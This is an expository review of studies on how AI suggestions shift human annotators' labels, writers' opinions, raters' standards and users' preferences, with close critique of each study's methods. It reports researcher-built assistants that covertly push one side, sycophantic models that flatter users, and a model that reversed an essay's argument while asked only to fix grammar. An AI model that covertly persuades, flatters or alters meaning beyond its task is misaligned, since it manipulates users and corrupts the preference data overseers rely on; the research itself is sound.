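*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers, whereas it is often debatable whether a suggested theme for a conversation is wrong. In the study, 2,784 crowdworkers checked greenhouse gas figures from ten tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the workers judged whether the statement was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, for example from business travel.) The researchers, not an AI, had written the statements, modeling the errors on ones that language models had made.

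How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of errors where the number came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. When the number broke one of the task's rules about which figures count, they caught only 31%.

Simple deference to the AI does not seem to explain the other 69%, because on one table only 21% of annotators accepted a suggested figure that was correct. Recognizing that it was correct required knowing about two different ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Annotators seem to have judged the suggestions in both cases by how well the number appeared to match the table, and to have made mistakes when appearances were misleading.

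Overall, annotators handled about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. Beck and colleagues calculated this accuracy from the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right, so someone who rejected every suggestion would still have scored 57%. The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can show which errors people miss but not how many they miss because of the suggestions.

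### Do experts resist?

In very small studies, experts moved a lot toward the labels a model suggested. One might have expected them to move less than crowdworkers, who have little reason to hold firm views about someone else's list of labels.

The earliest of these studies is *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024). Four specialists in international policy marked which of 20 topics came up in each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each did one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's topics already marked. The researchers measured agreement with GPT-4 using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches, so that 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa averaged .44 without the suggestions and .72 with them.

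Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for this difference, but they calculated it as though the 176 paragraphs per condition were independent. With only four experts, one or two unusual people could have a large effect. Agreement was higher with suggestions on all four transcripts, which is more reassuring, although the increase ranged from 9 to 48 points on a 100-point scale. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96, excluding one expert who was interrupted. Some of them may have been checking GPT-4's topics rather than reading for topics of their own.

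In an earlier stage of the study, the experts drew up the list of topics. The two who worked without GPT-4 produced a combined list of 27. The two who started from GPT-4's list of 22 ended up with 12, mostly by merging or deleting its suggestions. When all four met to agree on a final list of 20, they included five topics that GPT-4's list did not cover. One was policing and surveillance, which they defended strongly even though it came up in only a small part of the interviews. Talking with colleagues who had not seen the model's list apparently led the other two to consider topics they had overlooked because of its suggestions.

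*Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) adapted this design for education research. Six analysts read improvement plans by Missouri school principals and marked which of 13 topics appeared in each section. Their agreement with the AI was 55% when they worked alone and 73% when they saw its suggestions. Agreement between analysts also rose, from a kappa of .57 to .71.

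Yet none of the 13 topics became significantly more or less common. Akter and colleagues conclude from this that the analysts did not rely too heavily on the AI, but the study was too small to show that. The AI working alone assigned topics about a third less often than the unaided analysts did, and even this difference was not significant on any topic. The assisted analysts could therefore have copied many of the AI's choices without changing the totals significantly. For example, unaided analysts marked "Academic Assessments" in about 20% of sections, and the margin of error on the effect of the suggestions was roughly 13 percentage points in either direction.

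Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, did find significant changes in how often each label was used and which labels appeared together. Their annotators labeled social media comments about the housing market for how worried the writer was and what the writer blamed for high prices. In one round they worked alone, and in a later round the same people corrected labels from a language model. Agreement was also much higher in the later round.

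Using the same people in both rounds rules out the explanation that one group was more inclined to agree. Differences between the comments in the two rounds are also an unlikely explanation, because the model's own labels showed no similar shift. However, annotators may agree more on the second batch because they have learned the task. Adding a group that labeled both batches without help would show how much of the convergence comes from practice.

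*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found that seeing a model's labels hardly changed how often annotators agreed with it. Two annotators checked the model's emotion labels on 40 short texts, and later did the same kind of labeling with the model's answers hidden. They agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time when they could see its labels, and only slightly less often when they couldn't. Labeling took about 50% longer with the answers hidden, so the annotators checked another 160 texts with them visible. A study of two people and 40 texts could easily miss a moderate effect. There was also less room for an effect because each label was a yes-or-no question about whether an emotion was present. If most emotions are absent from most texts, two people will often agree by answering "no".

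### What makes the pull stronger or weaker

Anchoring is the pull of a judgment toward an answer seen first. Telling people where the answer came from doesn't seem to weaken it much. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators who knew the suggestions came from an AI found them about as helpful as did those who saw only "Suggested tags:", and both groups' labels overlapped heavily with GPT-4's. But many annotators who weren't told the source may have guessed it.

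An explicit warning did little better. In one condition, Akter and colleagues told analysts that AI suggestions can cause anchoring and asked them to be skeptical. The analysts agreed with the AI 71% of the time with the warning and 73% without it. They also worked faster with the warning, at 90 words per minute instead of 71, although more careful checking would normally slow them down. But everyone did the warned condition last, so practice could explain the speed and could also have hidden a small benefit of the warning.

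Annotators correct fewer suggestions when correcting takes extra work. Beck and colleagues required half of their annotators to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These annotators accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones, and accuracy was the same in both groups once the researchers controlled for other differences between annotators. The requirement would do more harm in a task where annotators' mistakes are mostly missed errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

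Offering half of the annotators a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10% made no clear difference to their performance. The bonus was small and most people could expect not to get it, so a larger or more certain reward might help. Annotators whose first three suggestions were all wrong treated the next seven the same way as annotators whose first three were all right. This counts against the idea that people decide early on whether to trust an AI and then stop checking.

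Attitudes toward AI were a better predictor. A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which gave an advantage to annotators inclined to say "incorrect". If a model is right 95% of the time, the same inclination could easily make the final labels worse. Skepticism in this experiment may be partly a general tendency to reject suggestions, and it is not clear that skeptics were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

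The format of the suggestion has some effect. When the software highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, 38% of them were chosen by all five annotators, the highest figure for any format. But annotators don't accept everything. On "Unmet community needs", GPT-4's F1 rose only from .45 to .55 after annotators had seen its suggestions, while Llama 3.1's rose from .42 to .76. The label and the kind of annotator were the same, so the quality of a model's suggestions probably matters. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are far behind the models of late 2026, so annotators might accept a larger share of a current model's suggestions, and more often be right to do so.

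Suggestions probably influence labelers most on ambiguous items, though none of these studies tested this directly. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, agreement among experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that different models labeled differently. When experts disagree this much without any help, several answers are defensible, and annotators can follow a suggestion without having to accept an obvious mistake. Disagreement between models could therefore be an easy way to find the items on which annotators should not see a suggestion.

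Schroeder and colleagues propose showing annotators how confident the model is, or offering alternative labels alongside its first choice. No study discussed here tested either idea. *WhoSaidIt* took a simpler precaution and showed annotators the model's labels only after they had recorded their own. Annotators may still defer to the model when they revise, but the dataset contains both answers, so its users can count how many labels changed.

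## How far do opinions move when a writing assistant takes a side?

People who write with an assistant that favors one side end up agreeing with that side somewhat more than people who write alone. The effect on what they write is more than twice as large as the effect on their opinions. These experiments mostly concern public issues such as social media or the death penalty. Participants are more likely to have their own views on these issues than annotators are to have views on the themes in a stranger's conversation.

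Most later work builds on an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, whose writing assistant used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The assistant suggested a continuation about a second and a half after a participant stopped typing. The software gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. It repeated the instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, because GPT-3 otherwise tended to follow the participant's own argument. In a sample of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions, 86% supported the intended side.

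The researchers had 500 other people judge the posts sentence by sentence. Participants who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with the favorable assistant were "2.04 times more likely" to argue that it is good. The figure comes from a logistic regression, which works with odds, so it probably means a rise from 28% to about 44% rather than to 57%. The critical assistant had an almost equal effect in the other direction. The two assistants also moved the later survey answers by similar amounts, 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations.

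Haste may explain part of the effect on the posts. A post scores −1 if the writer calls social media bad in every sentence and 1 if the writer calls it good in every sentence. Each assistant moved the average score by about 0.29. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But people who accept whole sentences from the assistant also finish sooner, so this doesn't show that slowing people down would reduce the assistant's influence.

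On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves, wrote 25% with the model and took 11.5% entirely from it. About a quarter accepted no suggestions, while a tenth let the model write more than three-quarters of the post. Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted suggestions often, and they see this as a sign that using the suggestions changed opinions. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions. The researchers could identify who already agreed only from participants' unreliable recollections.

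Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant's slant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), the researchers found a similar influence when they repeated the experiment with another topic.

### When only the text changes

An assistant can change the position a text takes without changing anyone's mind. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised after receiving comments from a human expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models, then used software to compare how far the students' and the models' revisions moved each essay's meaning.

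The students' own revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' revisions were much larger and all moved the essays in roughly the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks. When Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, edited the essay for grammar, it changed the sentence to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The students never saw these versions, so the change in the essay's argument cannot reflect a change in their beliefs.

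Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could use a chatbot in any way they liked, and 27 of them used it heavily, to generate a large part of the essay. Heavy use was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that took neither side. Heavy users were also more likely to report that the essay was less creative and not in their own voice, which suggests that some of them knew the text was not what they would have written. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and someone with no strong view about money and happiness may be more likely both to have it write the essay and to end up with a neutral one.

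Text is harder to separate from judgment when it comes with a score. Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference where AI generated or heavily edited about 21% of the reviews. Those reviews put less weight on clarity and significance, and their scores were a full point higher on average. Some reviewers may have adopted the model's standards, and others may have submitted a verdict they had barely considered. Reviewers who delegate the work could also be more lenient to begin with.

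### Autocomplete compared with a list of arguments

A biased assistant might change opinions just by supplying arguments the writer had not considered. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, the first of which tested this possibility. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments in detail.

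In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group wrote without help. Another had autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which offered phrases of about 24 words in favor of testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before starting. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, to make the purpose harder to guess.

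People who had used the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had written alone, on a scale where 1 meant "no", 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant "yes". A half-point shift would result if half the people moved one step, or if one in eight moved from 1 to 5.

The autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to put biased views into their own writing. That is plausible, but the two groups differed in other ways. People saw the list once, before writing the essay, while the suggestions appeared repeatedly, fitted the sentence being written, and came when the writer had paused to think of what to say next. An argument may get more attention at that moment than in a list. Still, the result counts against the idea that the arguments alone explain the whole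 shift.

The second experiment, with 1,097 participants, measured change better because the researchers had asked for people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone who began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view" got a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of participants who had the assistant moved toward its position, while the control group's did not.

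The control group and the earlier ratings let the researchers rule out regression to the mean and ordinary inconsistency as explanations for the average shift, provided that random assignment made the groups similar at the start. The researchers did not follow people for weeks afterward, so the experiments don't show whether the new opinions lasted.

### Why warnings may have failed

Some participants in the second experiment learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned it immediately afterward. Neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", team member Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci told Dolan the result was a surprise, since similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

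The warning probably didn't remove most of the effect, but it could have had a small benefit that went unnoticed. If participants were split equally among four groups (control, biased assistant without a warning, warned, and debriefed), each group had about 274 people. If the change in people's answers had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 0.17 points. A warning that reduced a half-point shift by a third would then be barely detectable.

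Warnings seem to work better when people can check the answer for themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by whether dark or light cells were more common, and the AI gave wrong advice on images with 60% dark cells. In the first phase, people who knew that the AI could make mistakes misclassified 32% of these images, compared with 35% for people who didn't know. In the second phase, the rates were 15% for those who knew and 24% for those who didn't. Unassisted participants misclassified 4% to 6%. Anyone who doubts the AI's advice can look at the cells again, but people can't check an opinion about fracking that way. They would have to guess how far the assistant had moved them and subtract that amount, but about three-quarters of those who had the biased assistant thought its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced".

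### People who accepted no suggestions

Roughly 30% of the people with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of its words, yet their opinions were also closer to the AI's position than those of the control group. This is some evidence that merely seeing the suggestions is enough to change someone's mind, but it is not conclusive, because these people selected themselves into this group after they had seen the suggestions.

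Random assignment makes the whole autocomplete group comparable to the whole control group, but the people who rejected every suggestion have no comparison group, because nobody in the control group had suggestions to reject. Suppose the control group averages 3.0 on the question about testing, and those who rejected every suggestion are mostly confident writers who already liked standardized tests and had their own arguments for them. If they would have averaged 3.4 without the assistant, they will appear to have shifted by 0.4 points even if the suggestions had no effect on them.

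Comparing people who accepted none of the AI's text with the whole control group could also understate how much they moved. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from the AI's position than the average person.

Knowing each person's earlier opinion, as in the second experiment, helps only partly. People who reject everything an assistant says against the death penalty are likely to have rated the death penalty most favorably beforehand. Their later ratings would then tend to fall through regression to the mean, which would look like movement toward the AI. Comparing them with control group members who gave equally high initial ratings would correct for this, but the two groups might still differ in how firmly they held their views.

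Participants can also take ideas from a suggestion without accepting its words. Someone who reads and rejects a suggestion about the Eighth Amendment, then writes their own sentence about cruel punishment, will count as having accepted nothing. To test whether exposure alone is enough, researchers could randomly assign some participants an assistant whose suggestions they can see but not insert, then check whether the arguments appear in their essays.

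### Three explanations for the shift

Williams-Ceci describes three ways that writing something could change a person's opinion. The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own beliefs. A person who opposes fracking but has just written in favor of it can reduce the discomfort by reporting a more favorable view. The second is self-perception. People who are unsure what they think may infer it from what they have done, as an observer would. Someone who has written that testing is fair, for example, may conclude that they support it. The third is biased scanning, in which the assistant directs people's thinking toward one side, so that arguments for that side come to mind first when the survey asks for their opinion.

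The three make different predictions:

| Mechanism | Who should shift most | What should weaken the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | People who wrote against a view they already held | An excuse for having done so, such as blaming the assistant |
| Self-perception | People with a weak opinion or none, if they regard the text as their own | Recognizing that the words came from the assistant |
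| Biased scanning | People who thought most about the suggested arguments, whether or not they used them | Thinking of arguments for the other side |

Biased scanning fits best with a shift among people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions, since it doesn't require them to have written anything they disagree with. But people who retyped the assistant's ideas in their own words could have shifted through biased scanning, dissonance or self-perception. The debriefings failed, which counts somewhat against dissonance and self-perception, because a person who learns that the assistant was biased has a good reason to disown the text. But most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, so they may have seen no need to disown anything. Williams-Ceci says that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

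Jakesch and colleagues considered simpler explanations for their results, including that some of the suggested arguments were convincing. They doubt that this explains everything, partly because the assistant affected posts from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. This is weak evidence about opinions, because a biased first sentence in a post may only show that the writer accepted the first suggestion.

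The mechanisms also differ in that dissonance requires an existing view for the text to contradict, while self-perception works best when the person has little or no existing view. A useful test would compare people who recorded firm opinions in advance with people who answered "not sure". The earlier ratings from the second experiment may already allow this comparison.

### Suggested words about job candidates

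An assistant can affect judgments without arguing for anything. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) had 672 people compare two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, whose résumés showed equal qualifications. Participants wrote about 150 words on each applicant from memory, with autocomplete from GPT-4o. The suggestions about John were always neutral. Those about Jennifer were neutral for one group, stressed traits such as confidence and ambition for another, and traits such as warmth and friendliness for a third.

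Participants accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions. In the group with suggestions about confidence and ambition, the share of words describing competence was 3 percentage points higher than in the neutral group, or about five extra words per evaluation. But the share of people who would hire Jennifer was similar across groups, at 44% in the confidence and ambition group, 41% in the neutral group and 39% in the group with suggestions about warmth. Differences of this size could easily be chance.

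The effect on pay is less certain than the paper's abstract implies. Participants offered Jennifer less than John in all three groups:

| Suggestions about Jennifer | Offer to Jennifer | Offer to John | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 |
| Warmth | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 |
| Competence | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 |

Liu and colleagues report that the gap was statistically significant in the first two groups but not in the third, and conclude that the competence suggestions eliminated it. To support that conclusion, they would need to show that the third group's gap is significantly smaller than the first group's. The two gaps differ by $628, and the published test results imply a margin of error of nearly $900 either way. Half of the narrowing also came from a lower offer to John, even though everyone had seen neutral suggestions about him. The results are consistent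 with a useful effect on pay, but also with no effect.

The suggestions more clearly influenced how much people liked Jennifer. About 57% of those who saw competence suggestions said they would enjoy working with her more than with John, compared with 67% in the neutral group and 71% in the warmth group. Liu and colleagues think this may reflect a backlash against a woman who appears ambitious. A more mundane explanation is that the assistant sometimes made Jennifer sound unpleasant. When a participant was writing something critical, it could offer phrases such as "takes charge too much" or "less approachable in group settings". Participants could then see their own evaluations while making the later judgments.

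Some participants may also have taken the suggestions as information. For the competence and warmth conditions, the researchers had given the model a slightly different version of a letter from Jennifer's internship supervisor, and participants could no longer see the résumés while writing. A participant who trusted the assistant's account of the letter could reasonably have changed their view of Jennifer, even though that account was false.

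### Open persuasion

Chatbots that openly argue for a position move opinions by an amount similar to writing assistants. In the first two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with an AI persuader raised agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that a writing assistant's suggestions shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12% of its range. The comparison is rough because the topics and scales differ, but short suggestions from GPT-3.5 had nearly as large an effect as conversations, typically 14 minutes long, with much stronger models.

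People were less persuasive than the AI. Ordinary online workers raised agreement by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Some of them would have crossed the midpoint anyway because people don't always answer consistently, but that doesn't explain the difference between AI and human persuaders.

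The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This pattern suggests that some people who changed their minds were responding to an impression of strong evidence, though others had surely learned something relevant.

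In another study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. A shift in donations is harder to dismiss as an attempt to please the researchers, because donating costs participants money. But when participants got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

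### Advice that takes the user's side

Many users ask chatbots about their own lives, and the model may be biased in their favor. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by AI systems sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an example from the study in which someone left their trash hanging on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of trash cans unfortunate.

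Cheng and colleagues' published paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. Two of the experiments also appear in their 2025 preprint. In one of those two, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other, 804 people read about a hypothetical conflict and judged it from the user's perspective. The differences were larger, at 2.0 points for being in the right and about 1.4 for willingness to repair the relationship.

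The one-point difference is notable because these participants knew far more about their own conflict than the AI did and, unlike paid annotators, had a personal stake in judging it correctly. But the study compared two AI systems, without ratings from before the conversation or a group that talked to no AI, so the sycophantic model could have made people more self-righteous, the other model could have made them more self-critical, or both.

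The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. This resembles biased scanning, because users who have mostly discussed their own reasons will have those reasons in mind when they judge who was right. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to go back to that model for advice. If developers train a reward model on such ratings, it will learn to score flattering advice higher.

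## Do preferences keep changing over repeated sessions?

Developers usually collect preferences in a single sitting, but people may use the resulting assistant for months. If using a model keeps changing what people want from it, a reward model trained on first impressions will gradually go out of date.

The quality of the evidence depends on the time scale. Close observations of a few people show their standards changing within minutes of grading. Controlled experiments show people's own judgments moving toward those of a biased AI over hundreds of trials. Two large randomized studies have measured political opinions and ratings of a chatbot over weeks of use. None of these studies tracked how the same users chose between model answers over many sessions, although RLHF relies on such choices.

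### Standards that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for when grading outputs changes people's standards. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The user chooses criteria, such as a word limit, and gives some outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The tool drafts several checks for each criterion and keeps the one that best matches the user's grades.

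Nine practitioners who had built such systems tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. Their task was to evaluate 100 outputs in which GPT-3.5 had picked out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and described each in a sentence. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

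Two participants, for example, at first rejected any output in which the model had extracted something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as "#Nike" and sometimes wrote just "Nike", and was unsure whether to accept the plain "Nike".

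The change to the proper-noun rule is more worrying than the change to the hashtag rule. The hashtag rule had not covered the case, so the participant had to fill a gap. The proper-noun rule clearly covered the outputs, but the participants relaxed it to fit what the model was producing. If overseers often do this, a model that keeps making the same mistake could be held to a lower standard.

Shankar and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. They conclude that people cannot settle the criteria completely before looking at outputs. Nine short sessions are weak evidence for such a general claim. The researchers supplied the task, and six participants began by asking GPT-4 to suggest criteria. A seventh did so after writing one criterion without help. Someone who accepts a suggested rule and revises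 it ten minutes later may never have held it firmly. A developer who has spent a year on a product might revise their criteria less.

Still, both participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria said it helped, and one of the others thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle if people graded for longer, because participants were adapting their standards to the particular outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs to adapt to. They compare this to courts, where standards keep developing as new cases arrive. The comparison is reasonable, but nobody in the study graded long enough to show whether the revisions would have become less frequent.

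One participant twice mentioned giving a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. In a retest, a person who does this will look stable even though their standard has changed.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) tested for drift with numerical ratings. The same people rated research ideas in two waves, and both waves included the same control ideas. The researchers tuned an idea-generating system to the first wave's ratings, then checked whether people rated its second-wave ideas more highly. Judgments drifted between the waves, so the researchers had to correct for this. In one version, they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the control idea from that person's second-wave ratings of AI ideas.

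Suppose a scientist's average rating of the AI's ideas rises from 5 in the first wave to 6 in the second. If the scientist's rating of the control idea also rises from 5 to 6, the increase reflects a change in how the scientist rates ideas rather than an improvement in the system. Without a control, a developer would wrongly conclude that the system had improved.

Ratings of the control ideas don't show why a rater changed. Reading many AI-generated ideas could make someone more lenient, but an idea may also seem better the second time because it is familiar. If familiarity is the cause, the correction is too large, because the AI's second-wave ideas are new to the rater. A group that rated only the control ideas in both waves would help separate these explanations.

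### Hundreds of trials with a biased partner

The clearest evidence that repeated exposure changes people's own answers comes from Glickman and Sharot, whose experiments had 1,401 participants in total. In the face experiment, participants revised many answers when the AI disagreed, and the answers they gave before seeing the AI's also changed over time. In these initial answers, they called 50.7% of the face sets "more sad" in the first block of trials with the AI and 61.4% in the last, after 300 trials. The correct figure was 50%.

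The AI's own figure was about 65%, so by the end participants had moved most of the way toward it. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and gave no arguments, so participants could learn only from the pattern of its answers. The researchers had trained it on the answers of fifty earlier participants, who called 53% of the sets "more sad", and the classifier exaggerated this slight tendency. Those answers were noisy, and a classifier that can't predict noisy labels well from the faces can still gain accuracy by favoring the more common label.

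With human partners, participants' first answers barely changed, from 50.6% "more sad" at baseline to 51.5% during the interaction. The comparison with the AI is slightly uneven, because the human partners said "more sad" only 54.8% of the time and so had less bias to pass on. Two other groups help separate the effect of the partner's answers from the effect of believing that the partner is an AI. In one, the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, and in the other they presented people's answers as an AI's.

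| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Answers changed after disagreement | "More sad" first answers, first block to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | No significant change |

Other people's answers had nearly three times the effect on participants' revisions when participants thought the answers came from an AI. The slower drift in participants' first answers depended on both the actual source and the label. Participants seem to have deferred partly because they expected an AI to be good at the task, and Glickman and Sharot point out that it is rational for people to learn from a partner they believe is better.

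Working with an accurate algorithm can also improve people's own judgments. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going from left to right. After they worked with an algorithm that always gave the correct percentage, their own estimates were off by an average of 13.5 points, down from 15.0. In a longer version with five blocks, the error fell by 3.6 points. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points made people less accurate. Over five blocks, it raised their own estimates by an average of 5 points, and the bias grew by about a point per block.

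Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the measured influence was equal. Asking annotators whether a model has changed their standards is therefore likely to miss harmful changes in particular.

The drift seen with simple classifiers also occurred with an image generator, Stable Diffusion. Glickman and Sharot had people choose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures from the generator. It had drawn financial managers as White men 85% of the time. Afterward, participants' choices were more biased toward White men.

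It is less clear how far these results apply to preferences. Faces that appear for half a second are hard to judge, and the first group of participants was right only 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People have good reason to look for help with a task this hard. A user who knows they want short answers has less reason to defer to a model that writes long ones. Participants also gave their first answers while they were still working with the AI, so the drift may have faded after they stopped.

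### Eight weeks of covert argument

In ordinary use, a chatbot has fewer chances to influence any one opinion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied such use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

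Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert effect could well be zero. If the three groups were the same size, the margin of error on the difference between two of them would be about 0.09 standard deviations, or somewhat less if the researchers adjusted for earlier opinions. Even the top of the resulting range, about 0.12 standard deviations, is only a third of the effect of one open conversation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small covert nudges on a political topic have little cumulative effect over two months of normal use.

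The biased writing assistants, by contrast, moved opinions noticeably in a single session without announcing their purpose, probably because participants had more exposure to relevant content. The researchers assigned the topic, and nearly every suggestion was about it. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may hardly ever bring up an economic policy. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of a covert campaign when users choose the topics. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

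That conclusion doesn't apply to annotation. An annotator who spends all day for eight weeks comparing a model's answers to medical questions is in a situation closer to 300 trials with a biased partner than to hearing an occasional remark about economic policy. The 21 points from the open conversation may not last, either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), most of the AI's immediate effect was gone after five to ten months.

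### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

People's preferences about the chatbot itself changed more over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers made five versions of the chatbot from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B using a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Here the trait was seeking a relationship with the user through humor, simulated emotion and personal disclosures. Adding the vector made the chatbot warmer, and subtracting it made the chatbot colder and more formal. Each participant talked to one randomly chosen version throughout.

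In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the advantage was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions had risen by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those used to train models overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behavior in the long run.

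Participants might instead have got bored and stopped paying attention to the scale, which would also shrink the gap. Kirk and colleagues point out that helpfulness ratings stayed stable over the month, but this is weak evidence against inattention because the warm and cold versions were rated almost equally helpful on average, leaving little gap to shrink. Answers to a weekly question about how sad people felt when conversations ended are better evidence, because inattention should have shrunk the difference between warm and cold versions there too. That difference grew over the month, though the increase was only just statistically significant.

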